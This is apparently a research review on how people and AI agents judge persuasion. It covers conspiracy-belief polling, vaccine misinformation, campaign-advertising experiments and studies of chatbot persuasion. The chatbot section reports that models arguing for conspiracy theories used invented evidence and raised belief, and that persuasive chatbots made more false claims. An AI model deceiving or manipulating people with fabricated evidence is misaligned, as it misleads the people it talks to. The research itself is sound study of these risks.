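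The share of Americans who thought more than one person was involved in President Kennedy's assassination rose from 50 percent in 1966 to 56 percent in 2021, but the share who believed Ronald Reagan's campaign had made a deal with Iran to delay the release of American hostages fell from 43 percent in 1991 to 12 percent. In 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018 polls in six European countries, belief increased in only one, Holocaust denial in Sweden, which rose from 1 to 3 percent.

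Pollsters usually ask about a theory when it is in the news, so some of the declines in belief may only show that people forgot about old scandals. Uscinski and colleagues checked whether new theories now start with more believers than older ones did, and found that they start with fewer. They acknowledge that suspicious people may have become less willing to answer polls, which would hide an increase.

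Their data end in May 2021, and later surveys are less clear. The Public Religion Research Institute reported that the share of Americans who believed in QAnon, the theory that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child-abusing elites, rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 23 percent in 2023. It counted people as believers if they agreed with several statements of the theory's main ideas. When Uscinski and his colleagues asked people whether they were believers in QAnon, 5 percent said yes in 2019 and 6 percent in 2021. Both measures can be right, since many people share QAnon's ideas without joining the movement. Change Research (2025) found that majorities of American voters held some conspiratorial views, but it polled only once, so its results can't show a trend.

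### What people mean when they say yes

Some of these answers are insincere. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, without naming either, and asked which had more people. Trump's crowd was plainly smaller, but 15 percent of his voters said it had more people, compared with 2 percent of Clinton's. Many of these Trump voters must have recognised the pictures and given the wrong answer to support their side.

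Adam Berinsky (2018) tried several ways of discouraging insincere answers to questions about political rumours, such as the rumour that Obama was a Muslim. They made little difference, so most people who endorsed these rumours probably believed them. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts (2023) estimated that this habit inflates measured belief in conspiracies and political falsehoods by up to half.

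One question in Uscinski's polls helps check for both problems. It asked about a plot to make people obedient with compact fluorescent light bulbs, a theory that researchers had invented for a survey. In 2011, 11 percent of Americans agreed with it, and in 2021, 12 percent did. Some may have found it plausible on the spot, but hardly any could have believed it beforehand. So if a tenth of the public endorses something absurd in a poll, that is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. But insincerity can't easily explain the 34 percent who said in 2021 that elites in government and Hollywood were running a huge child sex trafficking racket.

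Few people see much false news, which is another reason to doubt that it has misled whole populations. Nir Grinberg and his colleagues (2019) studied about 16,000 registered voters on Twitter during the 2016 campaign and found that 1 percent of them accounted for 80 percent of the exposure to fake news sources. Sahar Baribi-Bartov and colleagues (2024) found that 0.3 percent of registered voters on Twitter did 80 percent of the sharing of fake news in 2020. Most people's vigilance had little to do with their low exposure, because they didn't have to resist stories they never saw.

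A story that many people heard is a better test of gullibility. Within a week of the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11 percent of all Americans believed it, according to polling cited in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). Even if every believer got the idea from someone else, at least 78 percent of those who heard the claim did not accept it. They had few facts to refute it with, because almost nothing was known about the gunman at the time.

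### Refusing a vaccine

COVID-19 vaccination is a harder case for Mercier and Altay, because the people who refused it took the risk themselves. The health research organisation KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 deaths among American adults between June 2021 and March 2022.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how much of the reluctance to get vaccinated came from Facebook. In their survey experiments, more than 18,000 people saw various vaccine stories and then said how likely they were to get vaccinated. The researchers used the results to predict the effect of each of about 13,000 vaccine links popular on Facebook in early 2021, then multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of times users had seen it.

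Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than other stories, but they made up only 0.3 percent of views of vaccine stories. Allen and her colleagues estimated that the flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The most widely seen of these was an accurate Chicago Tribune report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. Its headline got almost 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined.

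People who trusted the Tribune were not gullible by Mercier's definition, since the paper had earned that trust and the report was true. They drew the wrong conclusion from a single death. Because the experiments assigned stories at random, they also show that such stories caused some reluctance and did not merely justify it. It is uncertain how much of this reluctance led to missed injections, since people do not always do what they tell a survey. An effect of about two points would still leave most refusals unexplained. Mercier thinks that vaccination seems intuitively wrong to many people because it puts something connected with a disease into a healthy body, and that they then look for stories that support their unease.

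### QAnon, the Capitol and believers who act together

After Donald Trump lost the November 2020 election, about a third of Americans told pollsters that Joe Biden had won by fraud. On 6 January 2021, more than 2,000 Trump supporters forced their way into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result. Many were QAnon followers, including Jacob Chansley, who went to prison for his part in the riot. If about 80 million adults professed the belief in fraud, about one in 40,000 of them entered the building. This suggests that the belief had little effect on what most of them did, but the few who entered interrupted the count for hours and injured about 140 police officers.

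Critics of the idle-belief account can object that doing nothing is often reasonable even for the fully convinced. A woman in Arizona who thinks an election was stolen can't reverse it alone, so her inaction is weak evidence of what she believes. When the president names a date and a place and she expects thousands of others to come, the same belief gives her a reason to travel. On this view, whether a belief is idle depends partly on whether its holders can coordinate, so they can start acting on it without becoming more convinced.

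*When Superstition Outperforms Truth* (Hajikhameneh, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups passed beliefs from one generation of players to the next. Players who held a false belief were more likely to make sacrifices and organised themselves into the most productive groups. The experiment shows that a shared false belief can support cooperation that requires sacrifice. The situation was very different from a riot, though, because the belief concerned an uncertain environment and the sacrifices were useful.

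Mercier can reply that the rioters were already devoted to Trump and wanted him to stay in power, and the story of fraud gave them an excuse. This is surely true of many of them. But Mitt Romney's voters also wanted their candidate to win in 2012, and they didn't riot when he lost. A justification is part of the cause if people would not have acted without it. The comparison with 2012 can't separate the effect of the fraud story from that of Trump's call to come to Washington, and people who thought they had the president's permission may not have expected to face any consequences.

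Some attacks happened without a crowd or leader. In 2020, people who thought that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus carried out scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. These attacks do not seem to have served an existing wish, since few people had wanted to burn down phone masts before. Still, the arsonists were a tiny share of the believers, most of whom did not act on their belief.

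### Trusting the wrong people for good reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy agrees with Mercier that people who hold absurd beliefs are usually not fools, but he is much less confident that their vigilance protects them. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he argues that nobody can personally check most of what they know about medicine, the climate or distant events, so it is rational to defer to people who seem competent and well-meaning. Deference fails when the information around them is polluted with false signs of expertise, such as sham journals and hired scientists. For example, the Heartland Institute, which opposes climate policy, published reports from a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", which a layperson could easily confuse with the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

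If Levy is right, teaching people to be more critical won't help much, because they would still have to judge experts by signs that someone can fake. People who "do their own research" may do worse than those who defer to experts. He would rather improve the information environment, for example by making it harder to pass as an expert.

Levy and Mercier disagree most about distrust. Mercier sees vaccine refusal as a failure to trust, while Levy would ask who told people not to trust the vaccines. American opinion about COVID-19 vaccines divided along party lines, and many conservatives heard doubts about them from politicians and presenters they had good reason to think were on their side.

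One large experiment supports the idea that the right source could have persuaded unvaccinated people. In October 2021, Bradley Larsen and his colleagues showed YouTube users in about 1,000 randomly chosen American counties a short advertisement containing Trump's endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccines. They estimated that it led to about 104,000 additional vaccinations, or only about 100 per county, at a cost of roughly a dollar each. The people it persuaded had been able to get a free vaccine for months, so they probably had not lacked information.

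### Talking believers out of it

Many psychologists think people believe conspiracy theories because the beliefs satisfy needs, such as a wish for certainty or control. If so, facts should do little to change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. A believer who cites a particular detail about the collapse of the World Trade Center wants an answer to that detail, and few people know enough to give one.

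The researchers asked American participants to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, give their evidence for it, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Most of those who believed one then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their reasons and instructed to change their minds. The rest talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

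Belief fell by about 20 percent of its starting level, and in the first experiment it was no higher two months later. A typical believer who began at 80 would end at 64, still on the believing side. In the original analysis of the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory fell below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Most participants went on believing, and Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, told Science News that the needs behind these beliefs remain (*Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*).

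A few participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control. Their belief in them didn't fall significantly. This suggests the model was not simply talking people out of whatever they had said, although there were too few such cases to be sure.

In 2026 the journal Science published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan reported that Costello and his co-authors had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added spurious rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted that September cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the effect is still about 20 percent and still lasts two months. In the Retraction Watch article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political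 scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

Later experiments tested why conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs and how far the effect extends. *Just the facts* varied the conversations with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found it even when participants thought the AI was human, so it doesn't depend on a special respect for machines. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, used such conversations with Republicans who thought the 2020 election was fraudulent, and the firmest believers changed their views most. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, had similar success with 1,224 people who believed those theories, which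 are much older than the claims about the election.

The method also worked when there were few facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tried it within days of the attempt on Trump's life in 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both times, belief fell about seven points more than in the control group. After the attack on Trump, the model relied more on pointing out how little anyone knew yet. A list of the known facts, without a conversation, reduced belief much less. The evidence was mixed on whether the conversations made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories.

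Behaviour was harder to change. The 2024 experiments found no significant fall in people's willingness to join a protest in support of their theory, and the conversations about Kirk had no effect on support for political violence. Both were already low, so they had little room to fall. The lack of change fits the view that most of these beliefs are idle, since changing an idle belief should not change much else.

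### Talking people into it

The debunking experiments support Mercier's claim that people respond to good arguments, even about theories they supposedly need. But in those experiments, the better arguments also supported the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, separated argument quality from truth. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The models were free to lie unless told otherwise.

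| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, the two effects were about the same size. The arithmetic of vigilance assumed that listeners accept far more honest messages than deceptive ones, but these participants changed their beliefs about as much in response to invented evidence as to real evidence. They could judge whether an argument would be convincing if its facts were true, but had no quick way to check those facts. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.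 That confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o presented false evidence, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation corrected it.

That swing was extreme, but corrections generally worked. In the first experiment, they left people almost six points less convinced than they were at the start. When the model argued against a theory, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one.

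Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes argued against them. Even then, it could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as the Tribune's headline did. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince, so the developer's choices protected them better than their own vigilance did.

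The experiments don't show that mass persuasion works, because each participant had a private conversation with an opponent who answered every objection. Mercier has always accepted that such conversations can change minds. Holding them with millions of people used to be too expensive for propagandists, but chatbots remove that limit. The participants were also undecided by design and had nothing to lose by being wrong, so they had little reason to be careful and few firm beliefs to check the claims against.

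Participants were more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. In the last experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When a model argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only about nine, which could be due to chance. In the spread formula, the lies raised a, the chance of accepting the theory, far more than s, the chance of passing it on. People who post a false story can lose their friends' respect, a risk they don't take by believing it privately.

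## Election campaigns, advertising and persuasion by chatbots, 2018–2026

The effects of mass persuasion are easier to measure in election campaigns than in wartime radio, because a campaign can choose at random whom to contact. A canvassing organisation visits a random half of the voters on a list and later asks everyone on the list how they will vote. If the two halves answer alike, the visits had no effect on average.

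Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 American field experiments and added nine of their own, run with the canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016. Earlier experiments had measured the effects of doorstep conversations too imprecisely to support firm conclusions, and the new ones increased the evidence on these conversations more than tenfold. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election. They guess that television and online advertising have no effect either, though fewer experiments have tested them.

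These experiments are stronger evidence for "minimal effects" than Lazarsfeld's panel, in which the two parties' efforts might have cancelled each other out. The opposing campaign didn't know which voters were on the visiting list, so it couldn't target them in response.

Campaign contact did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. It also had an effect many months before a general election when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect faded by election day. The same methods usually stopped working in the last two months before the vote.

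Campaigns could also win votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side spent heavily to find voters who would object to them. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, for instance, supporters of abortion rights learned that the Republican senator did not share their view. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to find which groups of voters it could persuade, then concentrated on those groups. Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported in a summary for campaigners that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

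These exceptions are consistent with the vigilance school's view, since voters responded when someone told them something new that mattered to them. But an average effect of zero does not show that the other voters were vigilant. Someone who reads a leaflet and finds it unconvincing looks the same in the data as someone who throws it away unread, or someone who would vote for her party whatever its candidate had done.

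### Advertisements for candidates and for groceries

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments testing 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 Americans. To make sure that people saw the message, they had some participants watch campaign advertisements, while others watched one for car insurance for comparison.

The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by an average of 0.056 points on a five-point scale, according to the corrected results in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. This is equivalent to one viewer in 18 moving by one point. The estimated effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

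Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. Democrats and Republicans also responded about equally, although most of the advertisements in the general election attacked Donald Trump. This differs from the split responses to Nazi and Russian broadcasts, and it counts against Mercier's prediction that messages mainly persuade sympathisers. The evidence is weak, though, because the margin of error on the difference between the parties was larger than the average effect.

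Researchers have also measured how advertising affects actual votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that online advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti (2018) had found a larger effect by comparing neighbouring areas that received different amounts of television advertising. They attributed this effect mainly to changes in which party's supporters turned out.

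Commercial advertising also tends to have small effects. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected the sales of 288 consumer brands. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1 percent. Over 80 percent of the brands would have lost money by advertising slightly more, and only a third earned back what they had already spent.

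### Why a small effect can be worth buying

Suppose a brand sells $100 million worth of soap a year and keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar in sales. If doubling its advertising raises sales by 1 percent, hardly any viewers have changed what they buy, but the brand earns an extra $300,000 before paying for the added advertising. The added advertising is a good investment if it costs $200,000 and a bad one if it costs $5 million.

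In a close election, even fewer people need to respond. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters, about one Florida voter in 22,000, had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. Coppock said in Yale University's release *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects as small as those in his experiments could decide a close election.

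All of this could happen without anyone being gullible. By Mercier's definition, a shopper who switches to a similar soap is not gullible, and a voter who is persuaded may have learned something true about a candidate. Some of the few people who respond may well be gullible, but an average doesn't show how many.

### Chatbots that argue about policy

Costello and his colleagues showed that a language model could change people's minds about conspiracy theories by responding to their own reasons. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, tested whether this also works on ordinary political questions. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 policy positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the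 conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

In the Science study, a 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model by about nine. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by contrast, models moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither interaction nor tailoring the message clearly improved on a single generic text. The Science study was much larger, so it could detect smaller differences.

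In that study, tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. Of the eight strategies it compared, giving people facts and evidence worked best. Models instructed to do this were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction.

Hackenburg and his colleagues then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims, using another model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They classed 81 percent as accurate. But most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

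| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

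Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26 points among people who disagreed at the start. A chatbot with this combination made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6, of which 16 percent were inaccurate.

The errors themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). More likely, a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts using bad ones.

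### Chatbots in three election campaigns

Rand, Gordon Pennycook and others tested whether chatbots could change voters' opinions of candidates during the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Opinions of presidential candidates should be harder to change than opinions about policy, since most voters already know a good deal about the candidates. Two months before the American vote, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). That is roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

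The smaller American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why campaign contact fails. By the autumn of 2024, nearly every American had an opinion of Trump and had been hearing the arguments about him for nine years. The effect weakened over the following month but did not disappear, and few people changed the vote they planned to cast.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so they had good reason to be vigilant about the source. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots' factual claims were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions. Supporters of either side who judged a chatbot only by how well it argued would have missed this difference.

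### Against debate champions and professional canvassers

None of these experiments showed whether a skilled human could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with five groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with a partner, without knowing whether the partner was human.

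The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose their topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and earned more when they persuaded more. After the first experiment, 43 came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

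| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament among the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average, while the most persuasive human, a coached debater, moved them by an estimated 9.9. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

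The AI models' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the models write at a human pace and length, the models did only as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but it can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' output from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

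### Donations and petitions

Agreeing with a statement takes no effort, so the researchers also tested whether AI could get people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour. After talking to a canvasser or to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

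AI also persuaded people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking with the AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

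But there was almost no correlation between how much a chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it got. Of the eight strategies, instructing the chatbot to use facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The petition results are therefore mainly evidence of mobilisation, which is easier than converting opponents and hardly requires sympathisers to be gullible.

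### Better reasons, or more claims than anyone can check

Much of this evidence suggests that vigilance works as its defenders describe. People changed their views most when they got the most information, and psychological techniques such as moral reframing added little or made messages less persuasive. Someone who learns more about housing policy from a chatbot than from a debater has good reason to change their view more.

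The other interpretation is that human vigilance evolved to deal with human speakers and can't keep up with a machine. A participant who heard 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes heard a new one about every 23 seconds. If each took a minute to look up, checking them all would take more than twice as long as the conversation. In the payoff inequality, m is the effort of checking, which the listener has to make for every claim, while the AI can add another claim with almost no effort.

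The results on accuracy support this second interpretation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. If vigilance were working properly, the truth of the claims should have made at least some difference.

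Even a list of accurate claims can mislead if a chatbot was told to argue for one side, because it could have produced a similar list for the other. A careful listener should therefore give 37 facts from such a source much less weight than 37 facts from independent witnesses. The experiments don't show whether people discounted the chatbot's facts enough, because nobody knows how much a perfectly rational listener's opinion would have changed.

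People could also protect themselves by checking only a few claims. If 30 percent of a chatbot's claims are false, looking up three at random would expose at least one falsehood about two times in three, and a listener could then distrust the rest. Participants had little reason to do this for a policy question in a paid survey. The results therefore show that people don't catch false claims when they have little to lose, which is less alarming than being unable to catch them when the stakes are high.

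The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). This is what content vigilance predicts, but the AI kept most of its advantage even with well-informed participants.

Source vigilance depended on what people learned about the sender. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that the label made no significant difference to persuasion, although nearly 95 percent of those who saw it believed it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that warning people that a chatbot was politically biased reduced its influence. This difference is sensible, because a biased source has a reason to mislead, while AI authorship alone doesn't make a message untrustworthy.

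### Outside a paid survey

Most of the effect on opinions disappeared within a year. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants in the expert comparison rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

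The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. Opinions that people form without much thought tend not to last, so this is some evidence that people found the AI's reasons convincing and were not merely overwhelmed. The evidence is weak, because the remaining human effect was too small to measure precisely.

All these participants were paid to take part and had agreed to talk to a stranger. Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University, said that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" (Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*). If 1 percent of voters had such a conversation, a 12.9-point shift among them would move average opinion by 0.13 points at first, and by about 0.02 points once most of the effect had faded. A television advertisement is much less persuasive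 but can reach far more people.

The stakes were also low. Someone who gives 20 pence more to Save the Children gives up little, and nobody in these experiments lost a job, a friend or their savings by agreeing with the AI. Mercier's claim that people resist messages when accepting them would do them serious harm has therefore not been properly tested with chatbots.

The companies that make chatbots may have less trouble getting people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence the outcome of a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

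## Whether AI agents screen what they are told, tested in 2025 and 2026

AI agents that shop for users, review code or answer customers read text from strangers, some of whom want to mislead them. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models consider who sent a message and whether its content is plausible, the two checks that Sperber and colleagues described in people. Models could often recognise an unreliable source or a bad suggestion when asked about it directly, but failed to use that knowledge when making decisions.

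### What the speaker stands to gain

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a guessing game. Two players each estimate how many more blue dots than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player has a harder picture and sees a number from the first. The number is either advice or the first player's own answer, secretly observed. A rival may give bad advice but has no reason to get his own answer wrong, so the observed answer deserves more trust. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards observed answers than towards advice, as people do, and further when the players shared a reward than when they competed.

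In another experiment, models judged recommendations in finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and what they earned from the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a mathematical account of an ideal listener, who assumes that speakers choose their words to maximise:

λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit)

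Here λ is the speaker's goodwill, from 0 to 1. Suppose a bad product would leave the listener 3 worse off and earn the speaker a commission worth 5. For a friend with λ = 0.8, recommending the product is worth 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 5 = −1.4, so she doesn't recommend it. For a salesman with λ = 0.2, recommending it is worth 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 5 = 3.4, so he does. A recommendation is therefore good evidence about the product if it comes from the friend, but nearly worthless as evidence if it comes from the salesman.

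The judgements of ordinary models correlated above 0.9 with people's and above 0.78 with the ideal listener's. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, matched the ideal listener less closely, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.72.

Wu and colleagues then gave models the text of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, and the correlation fell below 0.2. The extra material in real advertisements seems to have distracted the models, since their judgements improved considerably when a prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives. Part of the fall may be statistical. The invented speakers' incentives varied widely, but sponsors paid all the YouTube speakers, which left smaller differences for the models to track.

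### Knowing which source is better

A listener can also judge a source by its track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact. In the main comparison, one source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each of 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate session, which claim the model would support. They then swapped the records and asked again.

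The two reports were otherwise equal, so a model was more likely to be right if it sided with the better record. A model that always did so would switch its choice every time the records were swapped, an effect of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Correctly named the better source | Effect of the swap on its choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
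| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use that information in its choices. Some models responded to other features instead. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70 points depending on whether several reports came from separate observations or repeated a single one, a distinction people often miss when they hear a claim repeatedly. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 44 points when only the order of the reports changed, even though order is not evidence.

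These habits can change without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the question, the effect of the records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26 points. Organising those facts by source did not increase the effect further, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points. On a smaller model from the same family, the records still had almost no effect. The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers tried these changes on only three models.

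### Statistics that cannot be right

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested content vigilance using impossible statistics. Models read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then gave their own. One source, an analyst, supported his estimate with a sensible method, accompanied by valid statistics, impossible statistics or none.

In the customer-retention scenario, the analyst reported 75 percent from 2,400 customers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have shifted the result. With 2,400 customers, it should be about 3.5 points wide, but his was 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. In an advertising scenario, a test result was more extreme than the experiment's size allowed. In a public-health scenario, two measurements agreed more closely than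 their measurement errors allowed.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why the three scenarios should be considered separately. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate. If all four sources counted equally, the analyst's share would be 25 percent.

| Scenario | Named the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Influence with no statistics | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
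|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics in isolation but don't do so when they combine sources. The public-health results strongly support this. Five of the six models usually named the flaw when they reviewed the claim alone, yet all six gave the analyst more influence when the figure was impossible than when it was valid. The advertising results are little evidence that models fail to use what they know, because the models rarely recognised that flaw. In the retention scenario, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave a claim with the impossible interval about as much credit as one with no statistics, which is roughly what a careful reader should do.

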